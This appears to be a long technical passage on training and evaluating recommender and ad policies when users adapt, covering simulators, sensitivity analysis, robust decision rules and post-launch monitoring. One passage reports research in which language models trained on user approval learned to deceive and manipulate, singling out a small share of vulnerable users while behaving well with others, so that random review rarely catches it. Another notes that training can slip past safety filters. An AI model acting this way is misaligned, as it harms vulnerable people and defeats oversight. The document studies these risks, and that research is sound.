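To learn how attention changes, the ad website's engineers need to randomly assign visitors to groups that see different numbers of ads, and keep them there until their behaviour stops changing. Random assignment solves the weekend problem because each group will contain about the same mix of habits. Keeping visitors in the same group gives their attention time to change.

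Stopping early can leave the rule badly wrong. Suppose visitors who see five ads have lost 0.3 of their attention after four weeks. They might be halfway to an eventual loss of 0.6, or two-thirds of the way to a loss of 0.45. At two weeks, the first case would have given 0.206 clicks per page and the second 0.202, a difference about as large as the standard error for 20,000 pages. In the long run, the first gives 0.10 clicks per page and the second 0.14.

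The experiment also needs several ad loads, to check whether attention falls in a straight line as the ad load rises, and a group that switches back from five ads to two, to see how quickly attention recovers. Google's designs for studying ads blindness can supply these measurements. A simulator can then apply them to policies that no group tried, such as showing more ads to people who have recently seen few.

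Correcting old logs for selection bias, as Huang and colleagues did, cannot replace this experiment. In their simulator, a table holds each user's ratings, and the user clicks on any item rated above 3. The correction makes the ratings more accurate, but they stay fixed however many items the user sees.

Even the random ratings in their data can't show how people change. At Yahoo, 5,400 users each rated ten items picked at random. These ratings show what the users think of items they wouldn't have chosen, but not what they would think after a month of random recommendations.

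### One policy for many possible users

When engineers can't tell which simulator is right, they can train one policy in many of them. Roboticists, for example, train a controller under many friction values so that it can adjust to whatever surface it meets. Chen and colleagues applied the idea to drivers at DidiChuxing, a Chinese ride-hailing company. Each day, the system recommends a task to each driver and offers a bonus for completing it. The policy's reward is the number of orders the driver completes, minus the cost of the bonus.

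Chen and colleagues trained 15 driver simulators on data from different cities and with different random starting points. Their policy has two parts. The first is a neural network with a memory, which takes in the recent behaviour of a driver and of other drivers in the same city and produces a summary of the kind of driver. The second uses that summary to choose a programme. Because the best choice differs between simulators, the network is trained to tell them apart, and after launch it should distinguish real drivers in the same way.

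All the simulators were built from historical data, so they also shared some mistakes. When the researchers raised the bonuses in three of them, many simulated drivers responded implausibly, and about 15 per cent of drivers always showed one such pattern. A policy could exploit the drivers who appeared to work more when paid less.

The researchers therefore removed drivers who did no extra work for a larger bonus in any simulator, and kept each driver's programmes within the range of the previous 14 days. These two restrictions changed the forecast for the policy from an 8.1 per cent rise in orders and a 10 per cent cut in costs to a more believable 2.0 per cent rise in orders and 0.9 per cent rise in costs. The researchers also lowered the reward where the simulators disagreed, but disagreement alone couldn't have revealed an error that all of them made.

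In a seven-day live test, the adaptive policy increased the average daily reward by 6.9 per cent over the human-designed policy. A policy trained in the same simulators without the network that recognises drivers gained only 0.1 per cent. The difference is good evidence that adapting to each driver helped, and the 6.9 per cent gain is one of the better live results for any policy trained in a simulator.

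The study by Chen and colleagues is much weaker evidence about drivers' reactions to the policy itself. Each simulated run lasted at most five days, so training couldn't account for a driver who loses interest in the programmes over three months, and the seven-day live test wouldn't reveal this either. They also assume that drivers don't affect one another, although drivers who work longer hours may take orders from others in the same city.

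The method depends on the real users resembling some of the simulated ones. Chen and colleagues tested this in RecSim by making the simulated users increasingly different from those in the target environment. With a fixed set of 500 users per simulator, results got worse as the differences grew. Drawing new users in every round of training largely prevented the decline, because the wider variety included some who resembled the target users.

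The ad website could use the same approach by training one policy in simulators where each extra ad reduces attention by 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. After launch, the policy would infer the strength of the reaction from the change in clicks per ad. But if the engineers fitted all the simulators to the old logs, attention would stay at 1 in every simulator, and the policy would get no training on visitors who tire of ads.

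### Learning from live users

Another option is to skip the simulator and learn from small random changes to the live system. Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues did this at LinkedIn (*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications*, 2022) with notifications that can wait, such as a colleague's work anniversary. These enter a queue, and every few hours the system decides whether to send the top one. The state includes how many notifications the user hasn't seen, how many they received in the past week and how long ago they last visited, so it partly captures fatigue. The reward is a visit before the next decision.

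For one week, a small percentage of users received a version of the normal policy that, with a small probability ε, picked "send" or "don't send" at random. The researchers trained a neural network on the resulting records to estimate the total future reward of each choice.

Yuan and colleagues did build a simulator, but only to check their methods, and they did not use it to train the launched policy. In the simulator, they trained 128 policies on the same data with different settings, and only 38 beat the logging policy, which had collected the data. A firm therefore needs a way to reject bad candidates before launch. Yuan and colleagues estimated each candidate's results by reweighting the records. If a candidate would produce a state and action three times as often as the logging policy, the reward recorded there counts three times.

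In a week-long live test, the chosen policy increased visits by 0.30 per cent while sending 3.5 per cent fewer notifications. Users clicked on a larger share of the notifications and unfollowed them 4.4 per cent less often. Getting more visits from fewer notifications is an improvement, whatever caused it.

But Yuan and colleagues trained and tested over a single week, and they acknowledge that longer effects remain unknown. Running the same experiment for longer wouldn't fully solve this, because brief random changes rarely give a user a sustained change in experience. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the normal policy would not send a notification. The randomised version then sends one 5 per cent of the time, so it would send six in a row about once in 64 million attempts. The records therefore contain almost nobody who has received constant notifications for a day, let alone a month.

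Firms can limit the harm from exploration by making small changes, as Alibaba did with its bids, but they learn little about the effects of large changes that way. To learn how people adapt to five ads a page, a firm has to show some of them that many for months. Using a smaller group reduces the number of people affected, but not the burden on each of them.

### When changing users raises the score

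Once a simulator includes attention, an optimiser can find policies that build it up and then use it. On the ad website, alternating weekly between two ads and five brings an average of 0.124 clicks per page, about 4 per cent more than the best constant number of ads. Visitors' attention recovers in the two-ad weeks, and the policy exploits it in the five-ad weeks. This is fairly harmless with ads, but the same calculation applies to a reader's political interests or a person's trust in a chatbot.

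Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied auto-induced distributional shift, a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. If a news site scores its recommender by how well it predicts clicks, for example, the recommender can improve its score by making better predictions or by making readers more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to make readers more predictable hidden if the training method wouldn't lead the recommender to pursue it.

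A natural way to hide the incentive is to train the system for immediate reward only, with a discount factor of zero. Changing users pays off later, so such a system should have no reason to do it. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a player faces its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
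| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round. But a player who always defects gets −0.5 per round, while one who always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating stands for giving up some reward now to create a better situation later, as a recommender would if it spent time changing its readers' tastes. A system meant to maximize only its current reward should defect.

Simple learning algorithms defected. The researchers then added population-based training, a common method for tuning algorithms. It trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although each was still training only for immediate reward. Those that happened to cooperate were in better situations when the method compared scores, so it copied them.

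Even without this selection, the researchers found the same failure in Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. An agent that is cooperating now usually cooperated on the previous step too, so cooperation appears to earn more than it does.

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news site. Showing readers an article increases their interest in its topic, and readers come back more often if they like what they see. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests more and changed the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained. The experiment shows that a different training method can increase the change even if the score stays the same. It doesn't show how easily real readers change, because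 the researchers built these reactions into the site.

The finding also applies to firms that never use population-based training. A product team that runs ten versions for three months and keeps the one with the most engagement is selecting in much the same way. It could favour a version that changes users, even if the engineers trained every version to predict only the next click.

Language models can influence people in more ways than a list of articles can. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to earn approval, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

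Such targeting is hard to find by sampling. A firm that reviews 100 conversations with randomly chosen users has a 13 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable users. The users in this study were simulated, so the results don't measure how many real people a given tactic would work on. They do show that training can find a small weakness in a simulated population, and that weakness might be real or a mistake in the simulator.

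### Proposed remedies

Training for immediate reward is the simplest remedy, but it gives up the benefit of modelling the reaction. At Twitter, a policy with a discount factor of zero would send every notification. Krueger and colleagues' experiments also show that the incentive can return through how engineers select or tune their systems.

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that changes its users then leaves the benefit to whichever learner comes next. In the game, this reduced cooperation almost to the level of the simple algorithms, though it was still as high as 20 per cent in some runs with small populations. Context swapping didn't work well on the toy news site, and they concluded that other remedies were needed.

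A more direct approach is to subtract a penalty when a policy changes people's preferences. Carroll and co-authors tested this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They judged the same recommendations by the tastes that users had under the policy, by their tastes at the start, and by the tastes they would have had after random recommendations. The table gives results for policies trained in a learned simulator. Because the users were artificial, the researchers could compare the true scores with those estimated by a learned model:

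| Tastes used to judge the recommendations | No penalty, true score | No penalty, estimate | With penalty, true score | With penalty, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the policy | 6.40 | 6.49 | 5.48 | 5.78 |
| At the start | −1.24 | −0.80 | 5.61 | 4.94 |
| After random recommendations | −1.83 | 1.48 | 4.43 | 4.41 |

Without the penalty, the policy scored well only when judged by the tastes it had helped to create. The penalty lowered that score by 14 per cent but greatly improved the other two scores, which is a good trade if the estimates are reliable. But for the policy without a penalty, the estimate based on random recommendations had the wrong sign, making a harmful policy look acceptable. Estimating how tastes would have developed under another policy is also the problem that can't be solved with ordinary logs.

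Using the penalty requires deciding which changes are bad. People's tastes also change for good reasons, such as when someone discovers jazz or is persuaded by a sound argument. A policy that has to keep tastes as they were would discourage such changes. Krueger and colleagues therefore often prefer a system with no incentive to change people's preferences over one with an incentive to preserve them.

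For language models, Williams and Carroll consider two measures that may seem promising: further safety training, and using another language model to filter out problematic replies during training. Training can exploit a filter's mistakes, just as it can exploit a simulator's. If the filter catches 95 per cent of manipulative replies, the other 5 per cent still earn approval, and training could shift the model towards the kinds of manipulation that the filter misses.

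Engineers could also choose which reactions to simulate, for example by letting attention change while holding tastes fixed. Training would then reward the policy for not tiring people, but not for changing what they like. The policy might still change their tastes by accident, and a single variable can mix changes in attention with changes in taste. At Twitter, a long streak of opened notifications may mean that someone has learned to trust the app because its messages are relevant, or that they find sensational headlines hard to resist. The model assigns the same value to both streaks.

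## What can sensitivity analysis show before launch?

Before a launch, nobody has data on people who have adapted to the new policy. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, call the missing quantity the deployment effect:

τ = average outcome with the system deployed − average outcome without it.

A firm can calculate the second average from its existing records. Boeken and colleagues show that it can't calculate the first from them unless it randomises the launch or makes further assumptions. In a sensitivity analysis, the firm states such an assumption and varies it over a plausible range to see whether the decision changes.

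### Trying several values of *k*

On the website that can show one to five ads a page, each ad beyond two lowers visitors' long-run attention by *k*. The logs can't reveal *k*, but the engineers can calculate the long-run clicks per page for any value they like:

clicks = 0.05 × *a* × (1 − *k*(*a* − 2)).

| Ads per page | *k* = 0 | *k* = 0.1 | *k* = 0.2 | *k* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
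| 2 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.135 | 0.120 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.100 | 0.025 |

The *k* = 0 column shows the original simulator's forecast. The row for two ads has the same value in every column because visitors are already used to two ads.

A tipping point is the value of an unknown at which the best decision changes. To find one, the engineers set the click counts in two rows equal. Four and five ads bring the same number of clicks when 0.20(1 − 2*k*) = 0.25(1 − 3*k*), which gives *k* = 1/7. Repeating this for the other rows shows that five ads are best if *k* is below 1/7, four if it is between 1/7 and 1/5, three between 1/5 and 1/3, and two between 1/3 and 1.

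The tipping points are higher if the engineers only want to know whether a change would beat the current two ads. Five ads beat two if *k* is below 0.2, four if it is below 0.25, and three if it is below 1/3. A small increase can therefore be worthwhile even when users react strongly enough to make a large one harmful.

These figures assume that attention falls in a straight line as ads are added, but whatever the shape of the decline, five ads bring more clicks than two if each ad keeps more than 40 per cent of its present clicks. The threshold is 50 per cent for four ads and 67 per cent for three. People who have run ad experiments may find it easier to judge whether a loss of 60 per cent is plausible than to guess a value of *k*.

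A tipping point can settle a question even when the estimates are poor. At Pandora, each extra ad an hour would have lowered the total number of ads played only if it reduced listening by more than 22 per cent. The largest of the biased estimates from logged data was 11.5 per cent, about half of that. An analyst with only the logs could therefore have concluded correctly that more ads an hour would mean more ads played.

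### Choosing when the range includes a tipping point

Suppose the engineers believe *k* lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Five, four and three ads are each best in part of this range, so the engineers need a rule for choosing among them.

One rule is to pick the ad load with the best worst case. Another is to pick the one with the smallest possible regret, where regret is the difference between the clicks a choice brings and the most that any ad load would have brought at the same *k*. If *C*(*a*, *k*) is the number of clicks, the rules are

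best worst case: maximise over *a* the minimum over *k* of *C*(*a*, *k*)

smallest worst regret: minimise over *a* the maximum over *k* of [max over *b* of *C*(*b*, *k*) − *C*(*a*, *k*)].

| Ads per page | Worst-case clicks | Regret at *k* = 0.1 | Regret at *k* = 0.3 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.120 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.005 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.105 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 |
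| 4 | 0.080 | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

The worst-case rule selects three ads, which yield at least 0.105 clicks per page. The regret rule selects four, which never yield more than 0.025 fewer clicks per page than the best choice.

The worst-case and regret rules differ because the worst-case rule leaves out missed gains. For three, four or five ads, the worst case is always *k* = 0.3, so using that rule amounts to assuming that visitors react as strongly as they plausibly could. If *k* turns out to be 0.1, the site gets 0.135 clicks from three ads when it could have had 0.175, a loss that only the regret rule counts.

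If every value of *k* in the range is equally likely, the engineers could also compare average clicks. Three and four ads then tie at 0.12. Clicks change linearly with *k*, so the average equals the clicks at the middle of the range, where *k* is 0.2.

A firm that must avoid losing clicks has a good reason to choose three ads, since four might leave it with 0.08 clicks, a fifth fewer than it gets now. A firm that makes hundreds of such decisions can accept some losses and may do better choosing by regret or the average. However, removing an option that the regret rule has already rejected can change how the rule ranks the others. If the page had room for only four ads, which would rule out the rejected option of five, the best possible result at *k* = 0.1 would be 0.16 instead of 0.175, and three and four ads would tie with a worst regret of 0.025.

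### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process applies the worst-case rule to a sequence of decisions. Instead of one set of transition probabilities, the engineers specify an uncertainty set *U*, containing all the probabilities they consider possible. The value of a state is then

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × min over *p* in *U*(*s*, *a*) of Σ *p*(*s*′)*V*(*s*′)].

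The policy picks the best action, and an imaginary opponent then picks the worst probabilities in the set.

The result depends heavily on how the engineers define the set. Suppose that nobody currently leaves the subscription service described earlier, so each subscriber is worth 100 units. Showing more ads would raise daily income per subscriber from 1 unit to 1.2, but might cause up to 0.5 per cent of subscribers to leave each day. In the worst case, each subscriber would be worth 80.3 units, so the robust choice is to keep the current number of ads.

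But if the engineers allow for the same 0.5 per cent under both policies, the present policy's worst case drops to 66.9 and the robust choice is to show more ads. They have made the forecasts more cautious without allowing for the risk that matters, which is that the change itself drives people away. The uncertainty set should be narrow for the logging policy and widen as the new policy departs from it. One way to write this is

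distance(*p*, *p*old) ≤ ε × distance(π, πlog),

where ε is the reaction strength and πlog is the logging policy. In this example the tipping point is about 0.2 per cent of subscribers leaving each day. If the engineers are confident that the loss would be smaller, the extra ads pass the robust test.

The equation for *V* is easy to solve when the opponent can choose separately in each state, but that usually makes the worst case too pessimistic. Visitors who have tired of ads are tired of them morning and evening, on phones and laptops, yet the opponent could choose a strong reaction in some states and a weak one in others, whichever hurts the policy more. Linking the states makes the set more realistic, but Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, note that the problem then becomes NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an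 efficient way to solve every case.

Sensitivity analysis is easier if the engineers can describe users' reaction to a policy with one or two numbers. If one number, *k*, is enough, they can run the simulator at twenty values of *k* for each candidate policy and find the worst result. This takes more computing time than a single run but requires no new theory.

### Bounds for unrecorded causes

Kallus and Zhou address a different unknown, an unrecorded cause that influenced the logged actions. Suppose half of a service's subscribers saw extra ads last year, and 50% of the people who saw them renewed. If advertisers aimed the ads at people who were likely to renew anyway, showing the ads to everyone would produce a renewal rate below 50%.

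Kallus and Zhou limit the influence of the hidden cause with a number Γ, which is at least 1. If π(*a*|*s*) is the logged frequency of action *a* in recorded state *s*, and π(*a*|*s*, *u*) is its frequency among people with hidden characteristic *u*, they assume

1/Γ ≤ [π(*a*|*s*, *u*) / (1 − π(*a*|*s*, *u*))] ÷ [π(*a*|*s*) / (1 − π(*a*|*s*))] ≤ Γ.

Knowing the hidden characteristic changes the odds of the action by at most a factor of Γ. If half of all subscribers saw the ads and Γ is 3, then between 25 and 75 per cent of any group with the same hidden characteristic saw them.

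The renewal rate that would follow from showing everyone the ads then has these bounds:

| Γ | Lowest renewal rate | Highest renewal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |

The lower bound for Γ = 3 is calculated by weighting each subscriber who saw the ads by 1 divided by their true chance of seeing them. The weights can lie anywhere between 4/3 and 4, but they must average 2, because half of all subscribers saw the ads. The renewal rate is lowest when the people who renewed get the smallest weight, 4/3, and the others get 8/3. It is then (4/3) ÷ (4/3 + 8/3), or one third. More data of the same kind would make the bounds more precise, but would not bring them closer together.

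For long sequences of decisions, Kallus and Zhou use a weight *w*(*s*), which is how often the new policy would visit state *s* divided by how often the logging policy did. They calculate the lowest and highest average reward that any set of weights consistent with the logs and Γ could give. They tested this on two very small problems, a random walk between two states and a nine-square grid. In the random walk, each action appeared 50 per cent likely in the logs, although a hidden variable had made it either 25 or 75 per cent likely. The true average reward was 1.5, and the bounds for Γ = 3 contained it in every version they tried.

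The method can't bound the reaction to a new policy, because it assumes that past actions don't influence the hidden cause. This assumption holds for a subscriber's lifelong dislike of advertising, but not for attention that declines with every ad. Kallus and Zhou argue that the assumption is necessary because the bounds might be too wide to use without it. If the weights could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 on each of ten days, their product could be wrong by a factor of 58. The method does help engineers avoid the part of the fitting error that comes from misreading old logs.

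Kallus and Zhou recommend using their bounds to guide further data collection or a randomised trial, not to replace a trial. They evaluate policies and leave learning them to later work. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) takes up policy learning.

### Using a rough model of the reaction

If engineers can write down even a rough environment map, they can use it to choose a policy, which statisticians call a plug-in method. Miller and colleagues' approach of 2021 is of this kind. As Li, Li and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, it has two stages, learning the map and then using it to find the performatively optimal policy. If *D̂*(θ) is the estimated data distribution under policy θ, the second stage chooses

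θ̂ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over data from *D̂*(θ).

The estimate doesn't have to be exact. Suppose it is never more than a distance ρ from the truth, and the loss changes by at most *L* when a data point changes by one unit. Each policy's forecast loss is then wrong by at most *L*ρ. At worst, the forecast is *L*ρ too low for the chosen policy and *L*ρ too high for the best one, so the chosen policy's true loss is at most 2*L*ρ above the best policy's.

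The actual loss can be much smaller. If the true *k* is 0.2, three and four ads are equally good, so an engineer who guesses any value between 1/7 and 1/3 will choose one of them and lose nothing. Using a simulator that ignores the reaction also amounts to guessing *k*, because it sets *k* to zero, but nobody has to justify that guess.

A distributionally robust method allows for error in the map by considering every distribution within ρ of the estimate and choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss:

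minimise over θ the maximum, over all *D* within ρ of *D̂*(θ), of the average loss.

The choice of ρ raises the same difficulty as the uncertainty set for subscribers. If the engineers guess that *k* is 0.1 and allow attention to be 0.2 lower than predicted at every ad load, five ads still have the best worst case, at 0.125 clicks. But this treats attention under two ads as just as uncertain as attention under five, even though the engineers have observed it under two ads for years. If they allow an error of 0.2 for each ad beyond two, the worst case is the same as *k* = 0.3, and three ads have the best worst case.

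### Predicting how advertisers will react

Economic theory can sometimes replace a guess about the reaction. Bottou and colleagues (2013), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, applied it to advertisers in Microsoft's search-ad auction. Their equilibrium analysis assumes that each advertiser raises its bid until one more click would cost as much as it is worth. The platform doesn't know what a click is worth to the advertiser, but can work it out from the present bid:

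value of a click = (extra cost from a slightly higher bid) ÷ (extra clicks from a slightly higher bid).

If this value stays the same after a change to the auction, the platform can calculate the advertiser's new bid. For a small change in an auction setting θ, the total effect on revenue *R* is

d*R*/dθ = ∂*R*/∂θ + Σ (∂*R*/∂*b*ᵢ) × (d*b*ᵢ/dθ), summed over all advertisers *i*.

The first term is the effect with all bids *b*ᵢ held fixed, which a replay of old auctions estimates. The sum adds the effect of the changed bids.

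Suppose an advertiser pays its bid for each click, and gets 1,000 clicks a day for every dollar it bids above a $1.00 minimum. It bids $2.00, so it gets 1,000 clicks and pays $2,000. Bidding one cent more would bring ten more clicks and raise the cost by about $30, so a click must be worth about $3.00 to it. The platform is considering raising the minimum to $1.20. If the advertiser kept its bid at $2.00, it would get 800 clicks and pay $1,600, which is 20 per cent less. But an advertiser that values clicks at $3.00 would now do best to bid $2.10. It would get 900 clicks and pay $1,890, only 5.5 per cent less than it pays now.

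The two forecasts also give a rough range: revenue should fall by between 5.5 and 20 per cent if advertisers adjust only part of the way. However, advertisers may not know how their clicks depend on their bids, may have fixed budgets, or may move to another platform. The same approach is much harder to apply to people who read web pages, because they don't calculate how much attention an ad deserves, and the logs contain nothing equivalent to a bid.

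### A teaching policy that failed with real students

The clearest test of sensitivity analysis comes from education. In *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017) studied software that teaches fractions, along with a concept-learning task from earlier work. A policy for the fractions software chooses which of 155 activities a student does next. To find a good policy, the researchers collected records from more than 1,000 students who had worked through activities in a partly random order, fitted a model of how students learn, and used it to simulate new policies.

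The model predicted that an adaptive policy, which chooses activities to suit each pupil, would teach better than a standard sequence. The researchers then tried five policies on more than 300 real pupils and found no significant difference in test scores between any of them.

One reason may be that every simulated pupil did 40 problems. In the experiment, pupils with the standard sequence did about 48 problems on average, while those with the other policies did 28 or fewer, because the standard sequence used a type of problem that took less time. The simulator left out the policy's effect on how much practice pupils got.

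The robust evaluation matrix is a table with a row for each plausible model of how students learn and a column for each policy. Each cell gives the result of simulating that policy with that model. The table of clicks for different values of *k* is the same kind of matrix. If a policy does well only in the row for the model that produced it, its advantage probably comes from that model's errors. Doroudi and colleagues applied the matrix to their failed experiment and concluded that it could have shown beforehand that the new policy might not help.

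That was a judgement in hindsight, since they already knew the result when they chose the models. A better test came when the researchers used the matrix to pick a policy for a new experiment. The new policy gave pupils the quickest problems first and skipped any problem whose skills they had probably mastered. The models predicted that it would raise scores by between 0.31 and 2.23 points out of 16, and most predicted at least one point. With 220 pupils, the results were:

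| Policy | Average final score (out of 16) | Average gain over first test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard sequence | 8.12 | 1.32 |
| New policy chosen with the matrix | 7.97 | 1.55 |

Neither difference was large enough to rule out chance, although a trial of this size could have missed a small benefit. The gain of 0.23 points was below the lowest prediction.

All the models made the mistake of basing the time for each problem on the old records, where pupils had usually reached the quick problems after plenty of practice. When the new policy put these problems at the start, pupils took much longer to solve them. The pupils in the new experiment also differed from those in the old records. After the experiment, the researchers found that the models predicted a much smaller benefit for pupils from one school district.

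Using several models therefore protects against the peculiarities of any one model, but not against an assumption they all share. The rows of the matrix are useful only if they differ in their assumptions about whatever the policy might change.

Other education studies give some support to checking policies in more than one way. Three successful studies of teaching policies used some kind of robust evaluation beforehand, while several unsuccessful ones relied on a single model. But the successful studies also tended to have easier comparisons. Of 24 studies that found a benefit for at least some students, 17 compared the new policy only with weak alternatives, such as a random order. Only 6 of the 17 studies that found no benefit did the same.

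One of the successes used no simulated students. Mandel, Liu and colleagues, in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, chose a policy for a teaching game by reweighting records of real play. With 2,000 real students, the chosen policy raised a measure of achievement by 32 per cent. Reweighting needs no model of learning, but it works best for short sequences, because the logs rarely contain the long sequences a new policy would produce, as with LinkedIn's notifications.

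Students who differ from those in the records are a problem for both approaches. *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses one version of this problem, which is how to choose a policy for a new student or patient who has no records yet.

### Where the range comes from

All these methods need a number from outside the logs, whether a range for *k*, the width of an uncertainty set or a value of Γ. The best source is the firm's own past experiments, if they ran long enough for people to adapt. Google's studies of ads blindness could supply such a range for another change in ad load. Results from other companies are a weaker guide, as the gap between the estimates for Pandora and American television suggests.

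A firm without past experiments can run small ones. Li and colleagues propose estimating users' reaction by deploying slightly altered versions of a policy side by side, for example charging slightly different prices in different local markets. Their method uses one altered version for each of the policy's parameters, so it suits policies with few parameters. They use the results to calculate confidence intervals for the policy that repeated retraining produces.

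Small changes carry less risk but need far more data. Suppose the ad website keeps one group at two ads a page and another at an average of 2.1. If *k* is 0.2, long-run clicks per ad would differ by only 2 per cent. Estimating *k* to within about 0.05 (one standard error) would take about 800,000 page views in each group after visitors had adapted. If the groups differed by one whole ad, about 8,000 in each would be enough.

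Small changes also give little evidence about the effects of large ones. Visitors might barely mind a third ad but install an ad blocker when they see five, so the engineers would have to use their judgement to widen the range.

Sensitivity analysis covers only the kinds of reaction that someone has thought of. The website's engineers have so far considered attention but not the number of visits. If each extra ad also reduced visits by 5 per cent, five ads would beat two only if *k* were below about 0.18, instead of 0.2. This effect is easy to add once somebody thinks of it. The fractions researchers didn't consider that moving a problem to the start could make it take longer until they saw it happen.

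If the engineers widen the range to be safe, so that *k* could be as high as 0.4, the worst-case rule keeps two ads, because every increase might lose clicks. With a range wide enough to cover every objection, this rule will nearly always favour the present policy, because that policy is the only one whose long-run results the engineers know. The regret rule still chooses four ads for a range from 0 to 0.4, but at *k* = 0.4 four ads would bring only 0.04 clicks per page, 60 per cent fewer than the site gets now. When two reasonable rules disagree this much, the engineers probably need a better estimate of *k* more than a better rule.

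They can calculate roughly how much such an estimate would improve their choice. If *k* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3, the best choice without further information brings an average of 0.120 clicks per page. If they could learn *k* before choosing, the average would be 0.128. A perfect experiment would add about 0.008 clicks per page, or 6.5 per cent. If the site stayed at two ads during a three-month experiment, it would give up 0.02 clicks per page for those months and need nearly eight months afterwards to make up the loss. It would do better to show most visitors three ads straight away, since three beat two for every *k* in this range, and to keep small groups on four and five ads until their behaviour settles.

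## What should be measured after launch?

After a launch, a firm can finally observe how people react to the new policy, but many reactions take months. On the website that can show one to five ads a page, suppose the engineers switch some visitors from two ads to five and leave the rest on two. Visitors' attention moves halfway to its new level every 30 days. After *t* days, the five-ad group's lead in clicks per page is

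gain = 150% × 2^(−*t*/30).

The same calculation for three and four ads gives these results:

| Ads per page | Average gain in the first two weeks | Gain on day 90 | Long-run gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46% | 24% | 20% |
| 4 | 88% | 30% | 20% |
| 5 | 128% | 19% | 0% |

Five ads would do best in a two-week test, but they are the only one of the three options that brings no lasting gain. Five ads stay ahead of three until about day 78. Waiting three months isn't enough if the engineers average over the whole period, because the average gain from five ads over the first 90 days is still 63 per cent.

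Plotting the gain by day gives an earlier warning. The gain falls from 150 to 109 per cent in the first two weeks, a drop that would be easy to detect on a busy site. The engineers could try to predict the long-run gain from its values on days 0, 30 and 60, which are 150, 75 and 37.5 per cent. The second drop is half the first, and if the drops keep halving, the gain will fall to zero. But if chance raised the last measurement to 41.5 per cent, the same method would predict a lasting gain of 14 per cent.

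### Staged rollouts and holdouts

In a staged rollout, a firm gives the new version to perhaps 1 per cent of users, then 10, then 50, then everyone, and checks for problems at each stage. This catches crashes and slow pages while they affect few people, but it is poor at detecting users' gradual reactions. If the whole rollout takes two weeks, even the first users to get the new version are only 28 per cent of the way to their new level of attention by the end, and nobody remains on the old version for comparison.

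A holdout keeps that comparison available, as Facebook's ad-free group has since 2013. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that influence outcomes, notes that the firm can also retrain its model on outcomes from the holdout, which the model hasn't influenced. On the ad website, these records would show how people behave after a long time with two ads, but not with three.

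Members of a holdout should receive all other updates to the site, or the comparison will gradually include the effects of a year's unrelated changes. Shared software can also obscure the difference between the groups. If one program ranks ads for everybody and learns from everybody's clicks, the tired visitors' clicks will affect which ads the holdout sees. People who stop visiting must stay in the average, counted as zero clicks.

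### Why a drift alarm needs a control group

A drift detector is a program that raises an alarm when the distribution of incoming data changes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes treating drift detection as a set of statistical tests that compare data from before and after launch. Some tests compare the model's inputs, and others its accuracy. Accuracy tests need the true outcomes, which may be expensive, late or unavailable. A click is recorded within seconds, but a hospital has to wait 30 days to learn whether a patient returned in that time.

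A detector that monitors only the inputs would miss ads blindness, because the pages and visitors look the same as before. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) calls this kind of concept drift "target drift". The paper shows with artificial data that different causes of drift leave different patterns, which can help engineers narrow down the cause. But if people lose interest in shopping after the holidays, they also click less on the same pages, which produces the same pattern as ads blindness.

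Suppose the five-ad group's clicks per ad fall from 0.050 in December to 0.032 in January, and the detector raises an alarm. In the holdout, clicks per ad fall from 0.050 to 0.040, so the season has reduced clicks by 20 per cent. The five-ad group's January rate is 20 per cent below the holdout's, so the extra ads have reduced attention by a further 20 per cent. Without the holdout, the engineers would know only that clicks per ad had fallen by 36 per cent. The calculation assumes that January affects both groups in the same proportion, which is usually more plausible than assuming that it has no effect.

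A control group is just as useful when the detector raises no alarm. If a busy season raised everyone's clicks by 25 per cent while ad blindness cut the five-ad group's clicks by 20 per cent, that group's clicks per ad would stay at 0.050 (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). The detector would find nothing, but the control group's rate would rise to 0.0625, and the gap between the groups would reveal the blindness.

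### Provoking the reaction to detect it

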